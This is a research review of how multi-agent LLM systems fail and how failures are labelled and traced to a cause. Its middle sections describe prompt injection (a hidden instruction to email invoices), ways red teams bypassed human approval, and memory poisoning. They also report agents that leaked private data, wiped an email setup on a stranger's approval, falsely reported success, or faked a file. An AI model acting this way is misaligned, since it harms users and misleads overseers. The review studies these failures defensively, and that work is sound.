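In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This is meant to catch mistakes that one agent would miss. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debate tasks on questions about medicine, finance, programming, ethics and other subjects, using open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and in 3,211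 of those the debate had gone beyond one round.

The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these failed debates, and reached agreement badly in 83.4%. The first figure is less striking than it looks. A debate that has several rounds and still ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. Pitre and colleagues' comparison with 500 successful debates is better evidence, because the labelling model didn't know how each debate had ended:

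| Error found in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong reading of the question | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made reasoning errors just as often as failed ones, and 91.2% of successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. The groups differed in what happened after the errors, much of it in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Individual mistakes then became less common, while bad agreements became more common.

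Debate mostly preserved the initial majority's answer. On the six datasets for which Pitre and colleagues tracked majorities, about 61% of debates began with a wrong majority, and only about a third of those ended with the right answer. Groups that began with a correct majority kept it about 90% of the time. Agents in a correct minority changed the outcome in about 6% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%. On medical questions, however, groups that began with a wrong majority reached the right answer about 60% of the time. Pitre and colleagues attributed this to discussions that relied more on evidence.

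The experiments then varied one feature of the system at a time. Letting agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and a hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth but didn't make them right more often. These results cover only discussion among fairly small models. The study didn't include software agents or long tasks in which agents communicate through shared files.

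### Whether better models will remove these failures

Cemri and colleagues attribute most of the failures in MAST to how people organise agents, and conjecture that better models alone will not remove them. If they are right, engineers should focus on roles, message formats and checks, and contracts will stay useful as models improve.

Their main evidence is that better organisation helps when the model stays the same. Changes to ChatDev's roles and checks raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points. Sebin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MAST, report gains of up to 53% from larger changes, such as adding an agent that reminds the others of the current state, or no longer letting the model decide when to stop. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a group's organisation may be enough to predict how it will fail.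 A correct minority view disappeared when agents criticised one another's estimates. When they worked in sequence, later agents stated a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence.

That prediction is based on a few cases, and one of them fits MAST badly. In that case, the agents drifted to the midpoint between their estimates, which does not quite match any of MAST's 14 modes. The paper treats mode 2.4 as the closest and describes it as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding.

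This evidence doesn't test the conjecture, however, because showing that design matters for a given model doesn't show that the failures would persist with a better one. A test would hold the design fixed and change the model, and the IT agents come closest to this. Lost history fell from 24% of traces with GPT-OSS-120B to none with Gemini 3 Flash, and reasoning-action mismatch fell from 94% to 31%. MAST classifies lost history under system design and reasoning-action mismatch under misalignment, but a stronger model removed all of the former and most of the latter without any redesign. Pitre and colleagues' results also fit the conjecture poorly, because reorganising the team changed how the groups failed more than how often they failed.

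The conjecture seems reasonable for part of the list but too strong for all of it. Incorrect verification was still the main problem for the strongest of the three models. A booking agent can't work out which city the traveller lives in through better reasoning alone, although a better model might ask. Even a very capable agent can't verify a repair if it can't see whether the alert has cleared. Both failures come from a lack of access to facts, which the system's designers have to provide. Still, newer models have since overtaken all three IT models, and repeating the study with current ones could reveal even fewer remaining failures.

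### Instructions hidden in other people's text

So far the agents have misled one another by accident, but an attacker can also mislead them on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a model will treat as an instruction. The attack is direct if the attacker is talking to the agent, and indirect if the attacker leaves the text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

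Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's website. The page contains a sentence, in type too small for a person to notice, telling AI assistants to email the user's recent invoices to a certain address. The harness puts the page into the prompt along with the user's request, and the model receives both as text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user than the page, but doesn't guarantee this. If the agent follows the page, it sends the invoices using its legitimate access to the user's email, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. A harness can limit the damage by blocking the action, even if the model tries to follow the page's instruction.

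In a trace, an injection can look exactly like an ordinary mistake. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring groups of agents, matches attacks to MAST's labels. Task derailment may result from a direct or indirect injection, a corrupted memory, or a hallucination (a plausible invention by the model). MAST records what went wrong with the work, so an engineer who finds a derailed run still has to determine whether someone derailed it deliberately.

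Security specialists therefore keep their own lists of failures. In April 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy from its AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. The taxonomy separates security failures, which damage the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system, from safety failures, which harm users or society, for instance by giving some users worse service than others. It also separates novel failures, which only agents can have, from existing ones that agents make more likely or more damaging. It classes failures in the messages between agents as novel. The existing failures include prompt injection through outside content, the bypassing of human approval, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a malicious instruction into the agent's long-term memory.

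The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy relied heavily on interviews and forecasts. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, after the company's red team spent a year attacking deployed systems. Most of them are new routes for hostile text. It can arrive in the description of a tool, which agents read to learn what the tool does. One category covers the supply chain of tools and prompt templates, and another covers the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. For agents that operate a screen, the text can be hidden in an image or outside the visible part of a window. It can also build up over a long session, with no single step suspicious enough to set off an alarm, or quietly replace the agent's goal with one that looks like part of the task. Another agent can also send it while falsely claiming more authority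 than it has. In the seventh category, the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks a human, and the attacker uses these to plan the next step. The red team often got this information just by asking the agent for it.

The red team most consistently exploited old failures, though. Bypassing human approval ranked first, at "very high frequency". Attackers wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to need review. Injection through outside content was the most reliable way in. The team often combined it with memory poisoning, which only has to succeed once because the agent recalls the instruction in later sessions. Microsoft gives no counts, and a red team's results depend on what it chose to try, but the ranking is still a good reason not to treat human approval as a complete defence. Among other remedies,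 Microsoft suggests writing the approval request from the actual tool call, because an agent that has taken in hostile instructions may describe its next action misleadingly.

### Two weeks with live agents

Shapira and colleagues published whole conversations from their study with the repetitive email agent, which red teams at companies seldom do. They set up agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model persistent memory, scheduled tasks and messaging. The agents had email accounts, a Discord server and unrestricted shell access. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and most of them were talking to agents they did not own.

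One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. When Ash let slip that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and went ahead after she approved this twice. The reset wiped only Ash's local email software. Ash reported success, but the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

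Ash had asked for confirmation before an irreversible step, as a sensible rule would require, but it asked the wrong person. A rule like "Confirm before deleting" needs to specify who can confirm, and the harness needs some way to establish who is speaking.

Another researcher invented an urgent problem and asked Ash for a list of recent emails. He got 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine messages. A third experiment used Jarvis, an agent whose mailbox contained planted personal details. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank account and medical information. It had apparently reacted to the wording of the request. A program that searched outgoing messages for Social Security numbers would have caught the number however the request was worded.

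The agents also wasted resources. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with a thought and a question. They carried on for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. When asked to watch a file in a related test, Ash started two scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. The waste cost little in a laboratory, but a runaway loop elsewhere reportedly cost $47,000.

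Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they occur. Their agents were unusually exposed because the researchers went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. Even so, the agents refused some openly suspicious requests, such as one for their configuration files. The cases are good evidence of how an agent can go wrong when several people can give it orders, but they are a poor basis for judging any particular product.

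### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." It explains why testing each agent thoroughly and connecting only the ones that pass is not enough, even when one organisation controls every agent and nobody is attacking.

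One hypothetical example takes place during a city power cut. A grid agent manages the electrical network, and a communications agent writes public announcements.

1. The grid agent stabilises a damaged substation and reports, "Substation 7 is now stable." In engineering terms this is true. The substation is no longer about to fail, but it can't yet carry its full load.
2. The communications agent works from templates for public announcements, where "stable" means much the same as "fixed". It tells residents that their power is back and that they can use it normally.
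3. Thousands of people switch on their appliances at once.
4. The surge overloads the substation and causes a second, worse blackout.

A test of the grid agent would show that it reports accurately, and a test of the communications agent would probably show that it turns good news into clear announcements. Neither test covers the cause of the failure, which is that the two agents use "stable" differently. The communications agent can fairly be blamed for announcing something it hadn't been told, but the test designers would have needed to know what the grid agent means by "stable" to notice the error. A separate message field for whether the substation can take a full load would have prevented the misunderstanding. In contract terms, the announcement depends on an assumption that the grid agent never guaranteed.

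Groups can also fail because their members are too alike. Suppose three agents check payments for fraud and each misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad payment in a thousand. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, all three will miss one in ten, and their agreement will make those payments look safer. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using models from different companies should help, but less than the one-in-a-thousand figure suggests.

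In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of replying that there was no such list, and the other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, each spending more than eight hours, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The original invention was an ordinary single-agent error, but the shared file gave all the agents apparent evidence for it. A label recording who created the file, and from what, would have made it much less convincing.

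Permissions can fail in the same way when agents work together. An agent that isn't allowed to do something can ask one that is, and if the second agent assumes that the request is authorised, it will carry it out. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the result is one that those permissions were meant to prevent. Reid and colleagues recommend checking for authority at every sensitive action and passing on less authority with each delegation.

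How much of this a company can fix depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can impose a common message format and permission scheme. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on the rules, and their incentives may differ. On the open internet there may be no common rules, so an agent has to treat every message as unverified. People in industry told the researchers that groups of agents that companies had deliberately connected were still rare in mid-2026, apart from coding agents that hand parts of a job to helpers. But a company can end up in the third situation without choosing it. A customer-service agent built to talk to people may instead be talking to a customer's own agent, which the company's contract does not bind.

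## How a failure is labelled and traced to its cause

Before researchers can report what share of failures come from broken tools, they have to decide where each failure begins and ends in the trace, which step was decisive, what went wrong there and who was responsible. These decisions take judgement, so two careful people can label the same trace differently.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund on a pair of shoes. The agent takes four steps:

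1. It looks up the customer's orders.
2. It calls the refund tool with an order number, and the tool returns "refund failed".
3. It makes the same call again and gets the same reply.
4. It tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The money never arrives.

### Cutting the record into episodes

This trace could be counted as one failure (no refund) or three (a failed call, a pointless retry and a false message). Li and colleagues took their evidence from research papers and GitHub discussions and counted "failure episodes", each a piece of evidence about a single fault, with its symptom, its context and, where known, its trigger or fix. A language model that had not seen their taxonomy split the GitHub discussions into steps with one fault each. People then checked the boundaries, merging repeated descriptions of the same event and keeping distinct events apart. Under that rule, the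 false message is clearly a separate episode. The second refund call is harder to classify, because it repeats the first failure but also shows the agent ignoring an error message.

These choices affect the totals. Li and colleagues got 1,196 episodes from 467 bug reports and code changes, 301 of which produced more than one episode, so a single long bug report can count for more than several short ones. To allow for this, they resampled whole repositories (software projects) when they estimated their margins of error.

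### Choosing the decisive step

Most attempts to trace a failure look for one decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it by asking what would have happened otherwise. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ̃ᵢ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i. The decisive step is then

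i* = min { i : Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. If the agent made up the order number, this is step 2. Using the right number at step 3 would also have worked, so choosing the earliest such step is a convention. A labeller who can't rerun the agent also has to imagine the corrected run.

Other researchers use different rules. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. This matters when an agent corrects one mistake and later fails because of another. In an example they take from the Who&When dataset (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the original labellers had blamed an early mistake, but the agents got past it by switching from a web browser to a file reader. Barke and colleagues blamed a later step, where an agent invented a file path. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in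 *Diagnosing with Insights*, choose the failure that best explains the bad outcome, however late it comes. In the refund trace that could be step 4, because a customer who believes the message has no reason to ask again. Some datasets mark every error instead, though *DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive one is the most useful for repair.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In each run they looked for a decisive step, meaning the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, the agent had stopped while the goal was still within reach. For those runs they label the point at which the agent gave up, usually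 its last tool call or its handover to a human. In the refund trace, this would be step 3. The share of failures with a decisive step ranged from none of Mistral 24B's on airline tasks to 87% of GPT-4.1's on a telecoms benchmark.

### Naming the mechanism and assigning responsibility

Even if everyone agrees on step 2, the words "refund failed" don't explain what went wrong. Li and colleagues use a failed tool call to show how one symptom can have three different causes. Applied to the refund, they are:

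| What happened | Who was responsible | Where to look for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the order number | The agent | How the agent fills in arguments |
| The order number was right, but the payment service was down | The service | The service and the software that monitors it |
| The lookup tool returned a garbled order number, and the agent passed it on without checking | Both | The tool's output and the agent's checks |

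To tell these apart, a labeller has to compare the number in the call with the lookup result, and may need the payment service's logs. Li and colleagues call the third case "mixed", but also use that label when the evidence doesn't show that one party was mainly at fault. They gave it to only ten of the 1,196 GitHub episodes, so either shared faults are rare or labellers prefer to settle on one party.

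Each episode receives four labels: responsibility, type of failure, stage of work and capability. The type of failure comes from a list of 65, such as "tool misuse" and "external API/tool failure". The five stages are the model's training, understanding the goal, planning, execution and the final answer. The six capabilities are perception, learning, reasoning, action, self-regulation and interaction with people or other agents. For example, an invented order number is labelled as execution and action, and a pointless retry as execution and self-regulation. If a problem spans several stages, labellers choose the one where the defect entered, or where it first became visible if they can't tell.

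More than half of the records placed on the grid, 827 of 1,586, fall under execution and action. That cell also covers payment outages, so a record's position on the grid does not show what caused the failure. Something outside the agent caused 61% of the 771 GitHub episodes in the cell.

### How far labellers agree

One person did most of Li and colleagues' labelling, with a language model as a second reviewer. After the poor agreement in their pilot, they rewrote the rules for borderline cases, and a second person then labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels. Cohen's kappa was:

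| | Responsibility | Stage | Capability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 GitHub failures | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80 failures from papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Under one of their rules, a bad choice of tool counts as a planning failure if the agent made it in its plan, but badly formed arguments for the right tool count as an execution failure. Another team could reasonably separate planning from execution differently.

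People find it harder to agree on the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports first-round agreement of 0.72 on which part of a system was responsible and 0.64 on the step, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of labellers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had caused a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one annotator. Barke and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.89 for three people who labelled 30 traces using a shared checklist.

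### What papers and bug reports bring to light

Li and colleagues compared 397 failures from papers with their 1,196 from GitHub. The two sources give very different pictures:

| Type of failure | Share in papers | Share on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Tool misuse by the agent | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Misinterpreted perception | 8.6% | 1.0% |

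The gap may reflect what people report, so it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers study the wrong failures. When a payment service goes down, it produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, whereas a poor plan may just look like a disappointing answer and go unreported. The GitHub search also used words such as "error", "timeout" and "crash", which favour failures with obvious symptoms. Researchers often test agents in controlled environments and tend to be more interested in the model than in the outside services it relies on.

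Li and colleagues make no claim about how often each failure occurs in practice. GitHub failures remained concentrated in the execution stage after several checks, including the removal of the ten largest repositories, so the pattern isn't due to a few unusual projects. However, these checks can't detect unreported failures.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, also used GitHub, but gave each failure separate labels for the fault, the symptom and the root cause. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes in 40 projects. Two labellers found it difficult to agree on what counted as an agent project, with a kappa of 0.32 at first and 0.83 after they refined their criteria.

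Any programmer would recognise many of the 34 fault types. The largest group, with 72 faults, concerns the installation and versions of other software. The most common root causes were data in a format the receiving program did not expect (28.0%) and changes in software the project relied on (21.9%). Selecting closed issues and accepted changes probably favours faults that developers can fix in code, so the sample may understate how many faults come from bad reasoning by the model.

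Shah and colleagues then looked for labels that tend to occur together. They measured the confidence of a rule linking a symptom to a cause as the share of cases with the symptom that also had the cause. Failed authentication requests, for example, were strongly associated with code that mishandled expired login tokens. Such a link gives an engineer a good place to start, but it doesn't prove the cause in any particular case. Of 145 developers surveyed, 83.8% reported that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met.

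### Diagnosis with AgentRx

Reading traces is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each of 170 failed runs, or 62.5 hours in total. They first marked every failure in a run, then chose the critical one and assigned it to one of nine categories, such as "invalid invocation" or "system failure". They often had several failures to choose from. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a group of agents for web and file tasks, they marked 295 failures, an average of nearly seven per run.

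Their AgentRx system automates this work. It uses the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far to generate constraints. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies at a given step, and an assertion, which must be true if it does. For example, if an agent reports that 11 T-shirts are available, a constraint can check that number against the tool's response. A program checks some constraints and a language model checks others. A second model, acting as a judge, then reads the trace and the list of violations and identifies the critical step and its category. These constraints resemble the clauses of a contract, except that AgentRx writes them after the run has failed.

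The table compares the judge on its own with the best AgentRx setting for each measure. GPT-5 was the judge in both cases.

| Source of runs | Runs | Median steps | Correct step: judge alone | Correct step: AgentRx | Correct category: judge alone | Correct category: AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
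| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

The score on Flash is high in large part because its traces are short, and a judge choosing among three steps will often be right. Barke and colleagues' headline figure is an average improvement of 75% in finding the step, relative to the method from Who&When. The constraints themselves add about 13 percentage points on the customer-service runs and much less on Flash and Magentic-One.

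AgentRx can also mix up the parties in the refund example. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the service's endpoint was faulty. Most of the violations on the list were about how the agent made the query, so they pointed the judge towards the wrong kind of failure.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

The standard test for automatic diagnosis is still Who&When, which has 184 failed runs by groups of agents. In 126 of them an algorithm had assembled the group, and in the other 58 people had designed it by hand. A model reads the transcript and names the agent and the step responsible. The original study reported step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two sets. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models directly:

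| Model | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Models have clearly improved since 2025, but even the best of them fail to identify the step that caused the failure about half the time on short transcripts, and more often on long ones. Small differences between models mean little. The hand-crafted percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 runs. If so, Opus 4.8 identified the correct step in only one more run than Opus 5.

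Zheng and colleagues suspect that models can locate more failures than they report. Qwen 7B, a small open model, named the right step in 12.7% of the algorithm-generated runs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found it in 47.6%. But the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, so it may have picked up the labellers' habits as well as signs of real mistakes.

Other work supports that worry. On three sets of customer-service failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, is right 67% to 96% of the time. When they told a judge model to treat the point of giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, so much of its apparent error had come from not knowing the labelling convention. On Who&When, similar rules are right only 12% to 16% of the time, which makes the newer models'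 scores there harder to dismiss. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes judges that beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points after training on a benchmark's labels. These judges had learned to rely on where an agent's reasoning stopped, and they lost up to 99 points when the researchers added more task-related reasoning after that point.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

If an environment can be reset, researchers can test a diagnosis without relying on labels at all. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. The score is

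causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action,

with five attempts for each. The subtraction matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help.

Grok 4.7 did best on 62 failures that agents made consistently, at 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. There were five failures that no model could repair.

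In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Three models went back to step 34 and made the agent read an order it had skipped, after which it succeeded in one to three of five attempts. The last model changed a refund amount at step 42, which made the result worse. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked either the first group or the second wrong, although both groups' changes could make the run succeed.

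Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they picked the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repair. GPT-6.1 Sol was better at diagnosing a failure afterwards than at preventing it. It scored 45.2 points when it knew a run had failed, but 30.6 on the same runs when it had to intervene as they unfolded. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

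### Which label a contract needs

A symptom is what somebody notices, a cause is what produced it, and a remedy is what would have prevented or repaired it. The three can be in different places. Li and colleagues found seven agent faults on GitHub with a visible fix, and in three of them developers had changed the configuration, the framework or the documentation instead of the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 public incidents into 12 failure modes, and sometimes splits a mode according to what users could have done about it. Such labels are useful for designing a stop button, even when they reveal little about the model.

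A contract mainly needs the cause, written as a duty that one party failed to meet. A clause based on the symptom, such as "no refund call may fail", would make the agent answerable for a payment outage. If the agent invented the order number, a better clause would require every number in a refund call to match an earlier lookup result. If the service was down, the agent did nothing wrong by calling it, and the contract should treat a working service as an assumption. The garbled number needs two clauses, one on the format of the tool's output and one on the agent's duty to check it. Remedies help decide what the harness should do after a party breaks a clause.

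In most of Naagarajan and Streif's failed runs, the agent gave up, so a contract also has to require some action, such as completing the refund or telling the customer that it failed. The false message at step 4 would violate that requirement in all three versions of the refund, whoever was to blame for step 2.

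## Whether failure categories carry over between systems

Researchers develop a list of failure categories by studying particular agents. People who want to use the list on a different system can test whether it covers that system's failures, whether labellers apply it consistently, and whether using it helps improve the system. A list can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a list with the single category "the agent did something wrong" would cover every failure, and labellers would agree on it perfectly, but it would not help anyone fix the system.

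### What MAST can and can't describe

Li and colleagues compared their 65 failure types with the 14 modes in MAST. Every MAST mode matched at least one of their types, but 63% of their GitHub episodes and 67% of the failures they drew from research papers belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST.

They also judged 50 randomly chosen episodes one by one and decided that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas the comparison of types implied 33. The totals are fairly close, but the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 episodes (a kappa of about 0.32). Whether a list can express a failure is therefore a judgement too, and the 63% is a rough figure.

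Part of the gap may exist because MAST describes groups of agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it makes finer distinctions about coordination than their own list does. MAST also has no mode for an outside service going down, and they attribute 47.5% of their GitHub episodes to causes outside the agent. But outages can't explain the whole gap, because failures of external tools made up only 2.8% of the failures from papers, and two-thirds of all the failures from papers had no counterpart in MAST. Li and colleagues' list would also be expected to cover more because it has 65 types, while MAST has 14.

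Li and colleagues then tested their list on failures they had not used to build it. They froze the list, searched for papers published between July 2025 and September 2026, and extracted 69 failures from 12 new studies. All but one fitted an existing type. This is encouraging, but few failures could fall outside the list, because it includes general entries for failures that labellers can attribute to a party but can't explain further. The new failures also came from the same kind of source as many of the old ones.

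### Lists derived from a system's own traces

Researchers can make a new list of failure categories for each system instead of applying one list to all of them. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, present AdaMAST, a program that does this automatically. Cemri also led the work on MAST. The argument for AdaMAST is that nobody can list the failures of a role before the role exists, or foresee every mistake peculiar to one field. For example, an agent solving programming puzzles may take the best-looking option at each step when the puzzle requires it to compare whole sequences of choices.

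AdaMAST produces a set of failure codes, each with a name, a definition and a description of the evidence for it. It sorts the codes along three axes, according to where the remedy lies:

| Axis | Where the remedy lies | Example from a group of agents solving olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness or the way it organises the agents | Final answers break the required format |
| Role | The job of one agent or phase of work | A coordinator combines answers that conflict |
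| Domain | Knowledge of the task | A solver miscounts combinations |

A language model first reads a sample of traces to identify the field, the agents' roles and any recurring problems. It then proposes codes for each axis, removes duplicates and rejects codes without evidence. For the system and domain axes, it starts with general guesses about what tends to go wrong and keeps those that the traces support. Role codes come entirely from the traces, so a system without distinct roles gets none. A group of agents for competitive programming got 13 role codes, while a simple solver-verifier pair for mathematics got none. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works alone, so AdaMAST treated the agent's planning, editing and verifying as roles.

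Before anyone uses the list, it has to pass an agreement test. Four language models label the same five traces, none of which were used to make the list. They first work independently, then reconcile their findings and discuss the codes. The list passes if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 and its coverage score is at least 0.70. Otherwise, AdaMAST merges, adds or relabels codes and repeats the test with new traces, for up to five rounds.

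Cemri and colleagues point out that passing the test shows that the models can apply the list consistently, not that the codes are correct. The test is also easier than it sounds, because it measures agreement on the broad area of each failure rather than the exact code, and the models share a growing set of rules and examples for difficult cases.

### How much the derived lists overlap

If agents everywhere failed in the same ways, AdaMAST should keep producing much the same list. To test this, Cemri and colleagues compared its lists for six domains using the Jaccard index, which for two lists A and B is

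J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of codes on both lists divided by the number of different codes on the two lists together. Suppose each list has 20 codes and they share 5. Together they contain 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 different codes, so the index is 5/35, or 0.14. The index can look surprisingly low, since in this example each list shares a quarter of its codes with the other.

The six domains were competitive programming, command-line work, science questions, advanced mathematics, reading comprehension with arithmetic, and a simulated marketplace. The average over all pairs of domains was also 0.14. It rose to 0.50 when Cemri and colleagues replaced each domain's list of codes with the broad families those codes belonged to, such as looping, format violations and running out of context. They conclude that the domains share general kinds of failure but differ on nearly every specific code.

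The conclusion is probably right, but the average overlap of 0.14 makes the difference look larger than it is. The lists range from 13 to 44 codes, so the average would be only about 0.64 even if the shorter list in each pair were wholly contained in the longer one. AdaMAST also looks for codes specific to each role and domain, which lowers the figure further. The science and marketplace systems had the same six system-level codes, but their full lists have 16 and 14 codes, so their overlap would be only 6/24, or 0.25, if they shared nothing else.

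Differences in naming could also lower the measured overlap. One of the lists includes "premature termination" and another "premature reasoning truncation". Both describe stopping before the work is finished, but a program that compared names would count them as unrelated. Cemri and colleagues don't say how they decided whether two codes matched. They report an overlap of 0.63 between the system-level codes for reading comprehension and command-line work, but the final lists have 4 and 10 such codes, so the index can't exceed 0.40. They must have compared earlier versions of the lists or grouped some codes first.

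The most useful missing comparison is between two lists for the same system. If AdaMAST ran twice on different traces from one system and the lists overlapped by only 0.3, an overlap of 0.14 between different domains would be much less striking. There is some reason to expect variation, because Cemri and colleagues got 13, 17, 16 and 21 codes when they derived lists for the mathematics system from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces respectively.

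The figure of 0.50 needs similar caution, because lists drawn from a few broad families are likely to overlap. Two lists that each touched on a random half of the families would overlap by about a third. None of the six domains involves customer service or ordinary web browsing, so the comparison covers only some of the agents that a universal list would have to describe.

### Agreement with human labels

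To test whether people would recognise AdaMAST's codes, Cemri and colleagues used TRAIL, a set of 117 traces that four software engineers had labelled with 20 hand-written categories. A panel of four language models labelled the same traces with those categories and with 29 AdaMAST codes, using the same prompts. The panel's agreement with the engineers was 0.52 with the hand-written categories and 0.68 with the AdaMAST codes. It reached 0.73 when the models also had to cite passages from the trace and discuss their labels.

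The models matched the engineers better with a list that the engineers had never used, perhaps because its specific codes gave the models more concrete things to look for. This result applies only to three broad areas (reasoning, planning and the system). On the 20 exact categories, agreement was about 0.34. The 0.68 also depends on accepting any label that at least one of the four models chose. When two of them had to choose it, agreement fell to 0.50.

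The two lists are more compatible than the comparison between them suggests, because TRAIL's general categories could describe almost everything on the derived list in less detail. All but one of the 29 derived codes fitted a TRAIL category, and several codes often shared one. Six codes, including confusing two entities and starting from the wrong date, came under "incorrect problem identification".

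This evidence is of little use for judging whether people can apply a list consistently to a system it was not made for, because the AdaMAST list came from the TRAIL traces and language models did the labelling. In a proper test, people who had worked on neither list would use both to label traces from an unfamiliar system.

### Whether a tailored list improves an agent

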